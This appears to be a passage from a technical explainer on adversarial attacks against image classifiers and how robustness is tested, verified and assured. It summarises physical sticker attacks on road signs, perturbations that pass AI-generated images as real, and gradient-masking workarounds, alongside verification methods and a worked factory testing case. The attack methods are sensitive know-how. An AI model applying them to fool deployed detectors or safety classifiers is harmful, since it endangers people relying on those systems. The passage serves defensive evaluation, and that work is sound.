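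Much of an attacker's cost may come from engineering. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, who says the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature. Language-model agents can already do some of this kind of engineering, so attacks that are too expensive today may become affordable.

These are good reasons to assume that the attacker knows the model, but they don't justify limiting how much the attacker can change each pixel. A classifier that withstands every change of up to 8/255 per pixel may still fail when someone without access to its weights draws a line across the picture. Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are the most common. Such a defence would score near zero on a white-box benchmark.

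### Road signs, from the laboratory to the car

An attacker who alters a real object can't control the exact pixels that reach the model. The camera sees the object from different angles and distances and in changing light, so a faint pattern may disappear. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), a well-known early test, used changes designed to work across many viewing conditions. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier read it as a different sign, chosen in advance, in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving vehicle.

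The attack targeted a road-sign classifier, which only identifies the sign in a picture. A car also needs a detector, which finds the signs in a view of the whole street. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the doctored signs did not fool the standard detectors of the time.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. The researchers designed altered speed-limit signs without access to the car's model, printed them, and reported that the signs consistently fooled the model in real driving.

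*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes the first large-scale measurement of physical attacks on commercial traffic sign recognition systems. Some published attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain systems, but this success didn't carry over to other systems. The overall success rate was much lower than the researchers had expected from earlier work. They suspect that a major reason is spatial memorization, a common design in which the car remembers a sign after recognising it.

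A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a car films 20 frames as it approaches a stop sign, and stickers fool the classifier in 84.8% of them, independently of one another. If one correct frame is enough for the car to remember the sign, the attack works only when all 20 frames fail:

0.848²⁰ ≈ 4%.

The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there. If the car accepts the fake in just 10% of frames, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 is

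1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Successive frames look similar, so both figures overstate the effect. Still, attacks with the same frame-by-frame score can be weak against one function and strong against another.

Attackers can also tamper with the camera. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a sticker with small dots that is placed on the camera and makes a classifier misclassify the objects in view. The attacker has to reach the camera but doesn't need to touch any of the objects. A benchmark that alters finished images doesn't cover either problem.

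### Resizing, compression and detectors of AI images

Websites often resize and compress uploaded pictures, which can erase small changes to individual pixels. An attacker can prepare for this by including the processing in the search for changes that fool the classifier. Resizing can also enable a different attack, because shrinking a large photograph may discard most of its pixels, and someone who knows which ones remain can hide a different picture in them.

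Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, tested this on classifiers that tell photographs from AI-generated images. They generated 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion and took the photographs from STL-10, a standard research collection. Their attack was PGD, averaged over simulated resizing, compression and screenshots. It could change pixel values by up to 16/255, but only in a strip along the top or bottom covering 22% of the image's height, like a meme caption.

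These are the main results for a detector built on CLIP, a widely used image model, with the strip at the bottom. AUC is the chance that the detector rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random photograph.

| Attack | AUC | Accuracy | Fakes passed as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.996 | 97.0% | 5.5% |
| One change shared by all images | 0.923 | 82.5% | 34.5% |
| A separate change for each image | 0.705 | 88.5% | 78.0% |

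The last row can't be right if the test set was balanced like the rest of the data, because a detector that passes 78% of the fakes can be at most 61% accurate when half the images are fake. The same paper reports milder results for what seems to be the same test, with the AUC falling from 0.997 to 0.938 and the share of fakes passed as real rising from 1.0% to 35.6%. The accuracy reported with them, 82.0%, is consistent with those figures, so the milder results are safer to quote.

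Budhkar and colleagues give no results for processing without an attack, so their figures don't show how much harm the processing alone does. The detectors also had no adversarial training, and networks without it usually fail under PGD. The detectors may have looked too good to begin with, because the researchers enlarged the STL-10 photographs from 96 pixels wide to 224, and a detector could have learned to recognise the resulting blur. The study does show that simulated processing won't necessarily stop an attacker who plans for it, but it covered only one image generator and no real platform.

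### Query limits and human review

Papers on black-box attacks have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tried such attacks on cloud services and found them less effective than published results suggest. It attributes the gap to several common mistakes in how researchers measure the attacks. Companies that sell image recognition online can limit, charge for or monitor queries. But a limit on each account does little against someone who opens many accounts, and no query limit affects a transfer attack that works on the first attempt.

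Human review can make fooling the model pointless. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a driver who alters a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. If the misreading leads someone to check the photograph, the driver gains nothing, and covering the plate with mud would work better.

An attacker can exploit reviewers' limited time. The phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied sent experts about 290 pages a day that it could not classify confidently. An attacker who greatly increased that number might delay the review of the pages that matter.

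### Are AutoAttack's changes easy to detect?

A deployed system can also check its inputs for signs of tampering. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so heavily that even a simple check catches nearly all of them. Their detector breaks an image into wave patterns from coarse to fine and learns which strengths of these patterns indicate an attack. One version uses only the image, and another uses the classifier's internal values.

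The attacks targeted an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and each counted as successful only if it changed the label and evaded the detector. The ranges cover two ways of training the detector.

| Attack | No detector | Detector uses the image | Detector uses internal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0–7% | 0.3–2% |
| PGD | 99% | 0–9% | 0–2% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53–55% | 46–47% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 43–54% | 41–47% |

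The detector did little better than guessing on DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Lorenz and colleagues also tested AutoAttack with smaller perturbation budgets and concluded that other attacks still evaded the detector better. AutoAttack was easier to detect on larger images.

The main reply is that an attacker can target the detector too. Lorenz and colleagues trained their detector on examples of each attack and then tested it on the same attack, which was not designed to avoid detection. Gilmer and colleagues explain that this favours the defender, who can collect examples of a method the attacker has already committed to and learn to recognise them. If the defender has to commit first, the attacker can search for inputs that fool both the classifier and the detector. Tramèr and colleagues defeated *The Odds are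 Odd*, another detection defence, in this way.

How easily an attack is detected also depends on the network. An ordinary network fails under changes far smaller than 8/255, so an attack that uses the whole budget is easier to detect than it needs to be. An adversarially trained network usually takes a larger change to fool, so even minimum-change attacks on it might be easier to detect. Lorenz and colleagues didn't test this.

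False alarms are a further problem for a deployed detector. If the AutoAttack test contained equal numbers of attacked and unmodified images, the reported scores imply that the detectors wrongly flagged roughly 2% to 10% of the unmodified ones. If one image in 1,000 were an attack in real use, even a 2% rate would produce about 20 false alarms for every attack caught.

Lorenz and colleagues are right that AutoAttack's images are a poor sample of what a careful attacker would send. But AutoAttack is meant to test whether a harmful change exists within the budget, and an image can show that one does even if a detector would catch the image.

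### Malware and text

A pixel budget has no useful equivalent for many kinds of input. A malware detector may represent a program as a list of ones and zeros that record which features it has. Every change to such a list has an ℓ∞ size of 1, so a budget below 1 forbids all changes and a budget of 1 allows any. In text, adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word without changing it.

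Pierazzi and colleagues (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, explain what an attacker has to do instead. It is easy to compute a list of features that the classifier would call harmless, but the attacker needs a working program that has those features, and there is no general way to turn the list back into one. They set four conditions for a realistic attack:

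- the attacker must actually be able to make the changes;
- the program must still do what it did before;
- the result must look plausible to someone who inspects it;
- the changes must survive any processing before classification, such as the removal of unused code.

Adding code to give a program one harmless-looking feature usually adds other features too, some of which may look suspicious. Similarly, the total number of bytes, the number of packets and the average packet size in network traffic have to agree. A test that changes each feature separately can therefore report adversarial examples that no real program or connection could produce.

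Such a test can also miss real attacks. Gilmer and colleagues think it implausible that malware authors would limit themselves to small changes to an existing sample, since they can rewrite a program in many ways without changing what it does. Spammers have long misspelled the words that filters look for while keeping their messages understandable to readers. Pierazzi and colleagues got altered Android malware past a leading detector and a hardened version of it while meeting all four conditions.

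Deployed models often take inputs with fewer features than benchmark images have. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 53% of participants said that each of their inputs had between 10 and 1,000 features, compared with 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Tiny changes to each feature add up to less when there are fewer features, so image results may exaggerate the danger of tiny changes to such data while missing the larger changes that attackers can make.

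### Field data on incidents

Very little is known about how often attackers fool deployed classifiers. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom 24 had seen someone circumvent one of their AI systems. Only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Two reports were of corrupted training data, and in one of these cases workers who feared losing their jobs to automation had sabotaged the labels. The other three involved inputs to a trained model. One person described job seekers who used spam to improve their chances, and two described image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

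The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), based on interviews with 28 organisations, found that most lacked the tools to detect or respond to attacks on their models. An error caused by an attacker can look like an ordinary mistake, as the vehicle reports show. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that some attackers may already compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it, and they call for forensic methods to detect such attacks.

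*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that adversarial examples are only one way to attack a system that contains a model, and that it is unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed vision systems. To test whether benchmark scores predict resistance to real attackers, researchers would have to compare how often attackers beat deployed models with different robust accuracies. None of these surveys or case studies does that.

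## Can robustness be proved or estimated instead of attacked?

Researchers can prove that a classifier is robust, but so far only for networks that are much less accurate than the best ones. They can also estimate how often random changes cause errors, which is not the same as robust accuracy.

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower bound. If a program proves that a classifier labels an image correctly under every perturbation within a given budget, no future attack within that budget can succeed on that image. The share of test images with such a proof is the certified accuracy.

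### Bracketing the true value

Programs that search for these proofs are called verifiers, and their developers compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for CIFAR-10 networks from the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, which had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

| Network and ℓ∞ budget | Unmodified | Proved robust | Timed out | Range for true robust accuracy |
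|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CNN-7, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| Wide CNN-7, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |

The last column assumes that the verifier settled every image on which it didn't time out. For the first network, it proved 66.04% of the images robust. The 6.58% that timed out could all be robust too, so the true figure is at most 72.62%. For each remaining image, either the network misclassified the original or the verifier found an adversarial example.

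At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower than the narrow one's, but the wide network could still be more robust. The verifier left more of the wide network's images undecided, and the two networks' ranges of possible robust accuracy overlap.

### Bound propagation through one neuron

Most of these verifiers use bound propagation, which works out the range of values that each neuron can take when the input may vary within the budget. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, 0.5 and 0.3, and the attacker can move each by 0.1. The neuron computes

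z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.1,

and a ReLU then replaces negative values with zero.

1. The first input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second between 0.2 and 0.4.
2. The lowest z combines the smallest x₁ with the largest x₂: 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.1 = −0.3.
3. The highest z combines the largest x₁ with the smallest x₂: 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7.
4. After the ReLU, the output lies between 0 and 0.7.

The verifier does this for every neuron in the layer and uses the resulting ranges as inputs to the next layer. At the end, it computes a lower bound on the correct class's score minus each other class's score. If all these bounds are above zero, no permitted change can alter the label. If any is below zero, the image may still be robust, because the bounds may be too loose.

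These bounds are exact for a single neuron. They become loose in the next layer because the method treats neurons that share inputs as if they varied independently. Suppose a second neuron has the same weights as the first, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the method combines two ranges of 0 to 0.7 into a range of −0.7 to 0.7. These errors build up with depth. If the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to 2, the ranges can double in width at every layer, and after seven layers they can be 128 times as wide as the range of a single pixel.

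The leading verifiers reduce the looseness by recording how each output depends on the inputs. In the example, the ReLU's output always lies between the lines 0.7z and 0.7z + 0.21. Both neurons have the same z, so subtracting one output from the other cancels the 0.7z terms and leaves a difference between −0.21 and 0.21. The verifier can then split the problem into two cases, z above zero and z below zero. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the computed difference is 0.

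Splitting this way is called branch and bound, and with enough time it can prove or disprove robustness for any image on a ReLU network. But each neuron the verifier splits can double the number of cases, so splitting 20 neurons can produce more than a million. This growth is why verifiers time out, as they did in 2,994 of 60,000 attempts across the benchmark's six networks, two of which were trained on a different image collection.

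Training can make a proof easier to find. Kaulen trained these networks with MTL-IBP, a method that combines the loss on adversarial examples with a worst-case loss computed from the simple ranges above. This pushes the network towards weights that keep the ranges narrow, but it also limits what the network can learn.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the network's layers altogether. They turn any classifier into a "smoothed" one as follows:

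1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy.
2. Run the original classifier on all the copies.
3. Return the class that it chooses most often.

Suppose the original classifier chooses class A with probability at least p under this noise, where p is more than a half. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier will also return A after any change whose ℓ2 size is less than

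R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For p = 0.9 it gives about 1.28, so with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 ≈ 0.32. With the same σ, a radius of 0.5, the usual ℓ2 perturbation limit for CIFAR-10, requires p to be about 0.977.

The proof works by finding the worst classifier that is consistent with p. This has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Even for this classifier, a change of size r leaves the share of noisy copies in class A at

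Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

In the example, a change of 0.2 leaves at least 68% of the votes for A. At 0.32 the share can fall to 50%, so A is no longer certain to have a majority. Proving a larger radius would require knowing more about the classifier than p.

The theorem is exact, but nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the guarantee is probabilistic. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p. Their statistical test limited the chance of certifying too large a radius to 0.1% per image, which allows up to ten false certificates on average over 10,000 images.

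The sample size also limits the certifiable radius. Even if all 100,000 sampled copies get the same label, the test can't rule out a few errors among the unsampled copies. With σ = 0.25, the largest radius it can certify is about 0.95.

On a single graphics card, certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Prediction without a certificate needs fewer copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker's change slightly smaller than the radius can leave the vote nearly tied and force the classifier to abstain.

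Smoothing also lowers accuracy, because the original classifier has to recognise very noisy images. On ImageNet, σ = 0.25 gave 67% accuracy on unmodified images and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. For a radius of 3, the best choice was σ = 1, which gave 44% accuracy on unmodified images and 12% certified accuracy.

### Certified and attack-based scores side by side

Kaulen describes his networks as the state of the art in certified robustness. This table compares the better of his two networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with networks that researchers have tested only by attacking them.

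| Network, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Unmodified | Robust | Source of the robust figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson et al., 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack (upper bound) |
| Mądry et al., 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | AutoAttack (upper bound) |
| CNN-7, 2026 | 57.19% | 35.49% | Proof (lower bound) |

Loose bounds explain very little of the 38-point gap between the top and bottom rows. The verifier settled nearly every image for CNN-7, whose true robust accuracy is at most 36.83%. Unless AutoAttack badly overestimates the robustness of the other two networks, CNN-7 is the least robust of the three. Most of the robust accuracy lost in obtaining a proof is therefore due to having to use a network that a verifier can analyse.

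Someone choosing a classifier has to trade accuracy against proved robustness. CNN-7 gets 43% of ordinary images wrong. The 2024 network is far more accurate, but no proved lower bound supports its 73.71% figure.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. The mathematics may guarantee this, but the software can still have bugs. These are hard to spot because when one verifier reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the result may be correct or a mistake. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every case in a set of vision transformers, but these later turned out to be unsound.

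Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built test cases with known answers. They chose a random point near the edge of each permitted region and trained a small network to mislabel it by a narrow margin, while training it adversarially to resist attacks everywhere else in the region. They kept only the cases where neither PGD, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, nor AutoAttack found an error. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks.

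Any claimed proof for one of these cases is false. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou all reported such proofs. On one network with average pooling, a layer that averages neighbouring values, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported proofs for all nine false cases in one of their settings. Zhou and colleagues traced this to a shared software library, which handled pooling windows as if they never overlapped. Comparing the two verifiers' results would not have exposed the error, because they agreed. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, although its 2024 version made none on the networks it could handle.

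The hidden counterexamples are also a warning about attacks, because two very strong attacks missed them even though the networks have only 10 to 75 inputs. Zhou and colleagues trained the networks to hide these errors, so this is little evidence of how often errors are hidden by accident. But it shows that the isolated errors Mądry and colleagues couldn't rule out are possible.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included examples of this kind. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, which settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. They recorded 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, a newcomer. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, so not every incorrect result is a false proof. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor showing to a late bug that spoiled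 its counterexamples.

Many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds every result, in ways that can vary with software and hardware. An image very close to the decision boundary may therefore get a different label from the one in the proof. The organisers want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, it makes sense to use two verifiers that don't share code and to run an attack as well.

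### The chance of an error under random changes

Probabilistic robustness is the chance that a random change within the budget leaves the label correct. Testers can estimate it by sampling, but the result depends on how they choose to distribute the random changes.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 ways of training for this kind of robustness, using 229 networks of ten designs on seven image datasets. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results for an 18-layer network. The noise columns give the average share of random changes that left the label correct when each pixel value could move by up to 0.03 (about 8/255) or 0.12. They count only images that the network originally labelled correctly.

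| Training | Unmodified | Noise, 0.03 | Noise, 0.12 | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Uniform random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Worst of several random changes (CVaR) | 89.91% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 33.45% | 0.0% |
| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.35% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 46.53% | 47.39% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 49.46% | 49.18% |

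The ordinary network withstands 97.64% of random changes but fails on every image under attack, because a gradient search finds harmful changes that random sampling seldom finds. Repeated random attempts can find them too. An image passes *PRBench*'s strictest threshold if random changes cause an error at most 1% of the time. At exactly 1%, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of causing at least one error.

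The CVaR network's 33.45% under PGD is misleading, since its accuracy drops to zero under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

*PRBench* concludes that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and cautiously suggests there may be little practical need for methods aimed at it. Such methods do keep more accuracy on clean images, and the noise-based ones lose less robustness from training images to test images. The hybrid method looks for adversarial examples surrounded by large regions of errors. It comes close to adversarial training on every measure but takes about five times as long to train.

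The conclusion depends on leaving out the images that a network already gets wrong. Multiplying the noise score by clean accuracy counts those images as failures. At a noise level of 0.03, this gives 92.6% for the ordinary network, 93.3% for the one trained on uniform noise and 83.5% for the adversarially trained one. At 0.12, the adversarially trained network scores 79.5%, compared with 66.4% for the one trained on uniform noise, but a network trained on Gaussian noise reaches 79.6%. Adversarial training therefore looks like a poor choice for a camera with a little sensor noise and no attacker, though it is the better choice if someone may be searching for errors.

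### Do certificates make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that people expect more from certificates than the mathematics supports. A certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer won't change for nearby inputs, but not that the answer is correct. A classifier that returned the same class for every input, with a probability of 0.75 under noise, would be certified at every input. With σ = 0.25, each certificate would have a radius of about 0.17.

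An adversarial example can also have a certificate if it lies far enough inside the wrong class. A deployed system has no access to the true label, so it can't distinguish a certified correct answer from a certified error. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them which region they don't need to search. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

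They also object to the threat model, because an attacker can switch to a different norm or rotate the image. A guarantee in one norm can be much weaker in another. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values guarantees safety against an ℓ∞ change of only 0.5/√150,528, about a third of one brightness step. Cullen and colleagues fear "security theater", where an owner trusts the word "guarantee" and neglects other protection.

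Cullen and colleagues also consider the reply that partial protection is still an improvement. They accept this but think the false confidence may outweigh it. The reply seems stronger than they allow, at least on the point about wrong answers. Certified accuracy uses test images with known labels, so it counts only correct answers. If an attacker starts from an image that the system classifies correctly and certifies, and stays within the radius, the attack fails, even though the system sees only the altered image and can't tell that it was altered. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction will stay constant against an attacker who respects the limit. A defence tested only with attacks can't offer that guarantee.

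The objection about the threat model is harder to answer, because documented attackers rarely limit themselves to small pixel changes. Certificates are therefore most useful where something outside the classifier, such as a sensor's known tolerances, limits how much the input can change.

Cullen and colleagues think the only reliable information a deployed system gets from certification is that an input has no certificate. The system's owner could have a person review such inputs. With CNN-7 at 8/255, that would mean reviewing at least a fifth of ordinary images, because the network labels 57.19% correctly but has proofs for only 35.49%.

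## How is a stress test run in an assurance pipeline?

An assurance pipeline is the series of checks a model must pass before its owner deploys it, and again whenever the model changes. Much of the work in a stress test is deciding what to test and what result would be good enough. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out AMLAS, a general method from the University of York. The invented case below largely follows AMLAS's order and adds the adversarial parts.

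A factory buys cast metal brackets from several suppliers. A camera photographs each bracket on a conveyor, a classifier labels it sound or defective, and an air jet removes the ones labeled defective.

### The claim and the likely attackers

The test team first writes down what it wants to show: the classifier rejects defective type B brackets, photographed by this camera under these lamps, even if a supplier has tried to hide the defects. The claim includes the operating conditions because a change in them can make a classifier unsafe. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that its developers tested only in good light, which may no longer be safe if someone uses it in low light.

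A risk analysis then asks who would gain from an error and what they could change. The factory pays suppliers for each accepted bracket, so a supplier gains when the classifier misses a crack. The supplier could try to cause this in several ways:

- coat the whole bracket with a thin lacquer, which changes its brightness slightly everywhere;
- smear grease or paint over the crack;
- break into the factory's network and replace the photographs with pictures of sound brackets.

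No classifier can resist an attacker who replaces the camera's images, because it would never receive a picture of the real bracket, so the factory has to secure the link to the camera. For the lacquer, the team uses a threat model that limits how much each pixel may change. The smear needs a separate test, in which the attacker may change a small area as much as they like. The team also tests dirty lenses and ageing lamps, which cause errors without any attacker.

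### Budgets and the acceptance criterion

The 2021 AMLAS guidance warns that a pixel budget is of little use until someone translates it into operating conditions. For example, users can learn little about how a network will perform in rain from a proof that it withstands changes of less than 0.06 per pixel on one image.

The team therefore photographs 50 spare brackets before and after coating them with lacquer to measure how much the pixel values change. Lacquer too faint for the receiving staff to notice rarely changes a pixel value by more than 8 of the 255 steps, so the team sets the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255. For smears, it allows any change confined to 2% of the image.

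The acceptance criterion, the result the model must reach, depends on what the rest of the factory does. Staff quarantine a delivery once the classifier rejects three of its brackets. If the classifier rejects 70% of doctored brackets, a delivery with ten of them avoids quarantine only if the classifier rejects two or fewer. The chance of that is about 0.16% if the errors are independent, which the factory can accept. So the team requires the lower end of the 95% interval for robust accuracy on defective brackets to be at least 70% after every attack in the plan.

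It also limits how many sound brackets the classifier may reject. Without that limit, a classifier that rejected everything would score 100%.

The team writes all this down before testing. Otherwise it could try several budgets and report one at which the model passes. It also commits to a sample of 1,000 photographs, each of a different defective bracket, and keeps them from the developers. The AMLAS guidance requires a log of how testers kept the data from developers, because developers who see it may fix those particular cases without solving the general problem.

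### Freezing and attacking the model

Next the team freezes everything between the camera and the decision. This includes the weights, the resizing step, the decision threshold, the software versions and a median filter, which removes speckle by replacing each pixel with the median value of its neighbourhood. The filter is included because removing it would change the classifier being tested. The team stores a cryptographic digest of each file so that it can later prove which version it tested.

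A stress test starts with FGSM and a short PGD run, which are quick and expose mistakes in the set-up. For instance, if PGD fails on some photographs even with an unlimited perturbation budget, something is wrong with the attack or the gradients.

The team then runs AutoAttack, the standard suite. Its DLR loss needs more than two classes, and this network has only two, so the team substitutes the plain margin between the two scores and records the change. After the whole suite, the classifier still rejects 712 of the 1,000 defective brackets.

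### Sampling error

The measured robust accuracy is 71.2%, which is above 70%, but another 1,000 brackets would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error is

√(0.712 × 0.288 / 1,000) ≈ 1.43 percentage points,

and the 95% interval is 71.2 ± 1.96 × 1.43, or about 68.4% to 74.0%. The lower end is below 70%, so the test has not shown that the classifier meets the requirement. It hasn't shown that the classifier falls short, either. With this sample size, the team would have needed 728 correct rejections.

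A larger sample would narrow the interval, but slowly. At the same 71.2% success rate, the team would need about 5,500 brackets to raise the lower end to 70%. The team also can't keep adding brackets and checking until the result passes, because each check is another chance to pass by luck. It would have to plan a new test with the sample size fixed in advance.

The calculation assumes the photographs are independent. Suppose the 1,000 photographs had shown only 200 brackets, five times each, and all five photographs of a bracket usually passed or failed together. The sample would contain little more information than 200 independent photographs, and the interval would widen to about 64.9–77.5%. Results for subgroups are also less certain. If 100 of the brackets had cracks and the classifier rejected 64 of those, the interval for cracked brackets would be about 55–73%.

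These intervals estimate how the same attacks would do on other brackets of the same kind. They do not cover attacks the team has not tried, so a stronger attack could bring the figure below the whole interval.

### The adaptive attack

The AutoAttack run has already produced a warning of gradient masking. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, succeeded on nine brackets where the gradient attacks had failed. That is 0.9 points, above the warning threshold of 0.2.

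The team suspects the median filter because, on the backward pass, it sends the gradient to only one pixel in each neighbourhood. This gives an attack incomplete information about which pixels matter. The team therefore builds an adaptive attack that uses BPDA, with a plain average as the smooth substitute for the filter.

This attack succeeds on another 57 brackets and leaves 655 correctly classified, so robust accuracy falls to 65.5%, with an interval of about 62.6% to 68.4%. The new estimate lies outside the earlier interval. If the team had spent its money on 5,500 brackets and run only the standard suite, its estimate would have been precise but several points too high.

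### Testing the whole system

The classifier has failed, but the team still needs to know how the whole system behaves. The US defence department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) asks its teams whether they test the assembled system as well as its components.

A team first checks whether the deployed model is the one it attacked. Paterson and colleagues describe a road-sign detector that its developers build in one software library and install in the car with a lighter one, which stores the weights less precisely. The installed version may do worse, so they rerun the verification on the car's hardware. The bracket team does the same on the computer beside the conveyor.

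The team then lacquers and greases 60 defective brackets, using the attack results as a guide, and sends them down the line. Even if the line removes all 60, the true miss rate could be nearly 5%, because a line with that miss rate would still catch all 60 about one time in 20. The result also covers only the coatings the team thought of and managed to apply.

Other parts of a system can make up for a classifier's mistakes. The AMLAS guidance gives the example of a car that detects pedestrians with 80% accuracy on each camera frame and uses the majority result from several frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. But an attack that works on one frame may well work on all five, in which case taking the majority wouldn't help.

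The factory's quarantine rule has the same weakness. A lacquer that hides one crack probably hides similar ones too, so the true chance that a doctored delivery escapes quarantine is likely higher than 0.16%.

### Recording the result and deciding

The team records which attacks succeeded on each bracket, along with the budgets, the number of steps, the random seeds, the software versions and the change it made to AutoAttack. It also keeps the altered images so that anyone can run the classifier on them and confirm the errors. The AMLAS verification log has to include the reason for each test as well as the method.

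The classifier doesn't meet the criterion set at the start, so the factory can't release it as the only inspector. At 65.5%, the chance of a ten-bracket delivery escaping is still only about 0.4%, again assuming independent errors. That may justify a lower requirement next time, but it's a poor reason to pass this model, because a team that can change the requirement after seeing the result can pass almost any model.

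The factory decides to use the classifier as a first check, and people inspect every bracket it accepts. Meanwhile the developers replace the median filter and retrain the network. The next version will need new test brackets, because the developers now know which of the old ones caused errors.

The release decision also lists the events that will trigger another test:

- any change to the weights, the preprocessing, the software or the hardware;
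- a new camera, lamp, supplier or metal finish;
- a published attack that does better than the ones in the plan;
- an incident, or an unexplained shift in the share of brackets that the classifier rejects.

Under AMLAS, developers repeat the deployment stage for every update. This is harder when the model belongs to someone else. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that an outside supplier may update a model without telling the system's owner, who then can't keep the tested version fixed. A factory that rents its classifier should ask for fixed versions, or at least test the classifier on the same stored photographs every day to detect changes.

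Rerunning old adversarial examples is a useful quick check, but the team made them for the previous network. A new network may classify all of them correctly and still fail when the team runs a new attack against it.

### Tools and who maintains them

The team can use ready-made attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a free Python library that began at IBM and now belongs to the Linux Foundation's AI and data arm. Cankurt, in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, counts more than 55 attacks and 30 defences. They cover changes to inputs, poisoned training data, model theft and leaks of private data. In June 2026, releasealert.dev's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* still listed version 1.20.1, from July 2025, as the newest.

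NIST, the US standards agency, released Dioptra as free software in July 2024. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a modular testbed in which researchers can swap datasets, models, attacks and defences. This makes it better suited to comparing many combinations than to running a single quick attack. NIST originally built it to test image classifiers, according to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*.

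Armory runs complete, repeatable evaluations. It came out of GARD, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, and DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* lists it with ART among the results. The original version can still be found online, but it is not a good starting point because it has a successor. Two Six Labs' *Armory-library* describes this successor, which the company developed as the research programme ended. When Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library* indexed the successor in 2025, the latest code change was from 14 July 2025.

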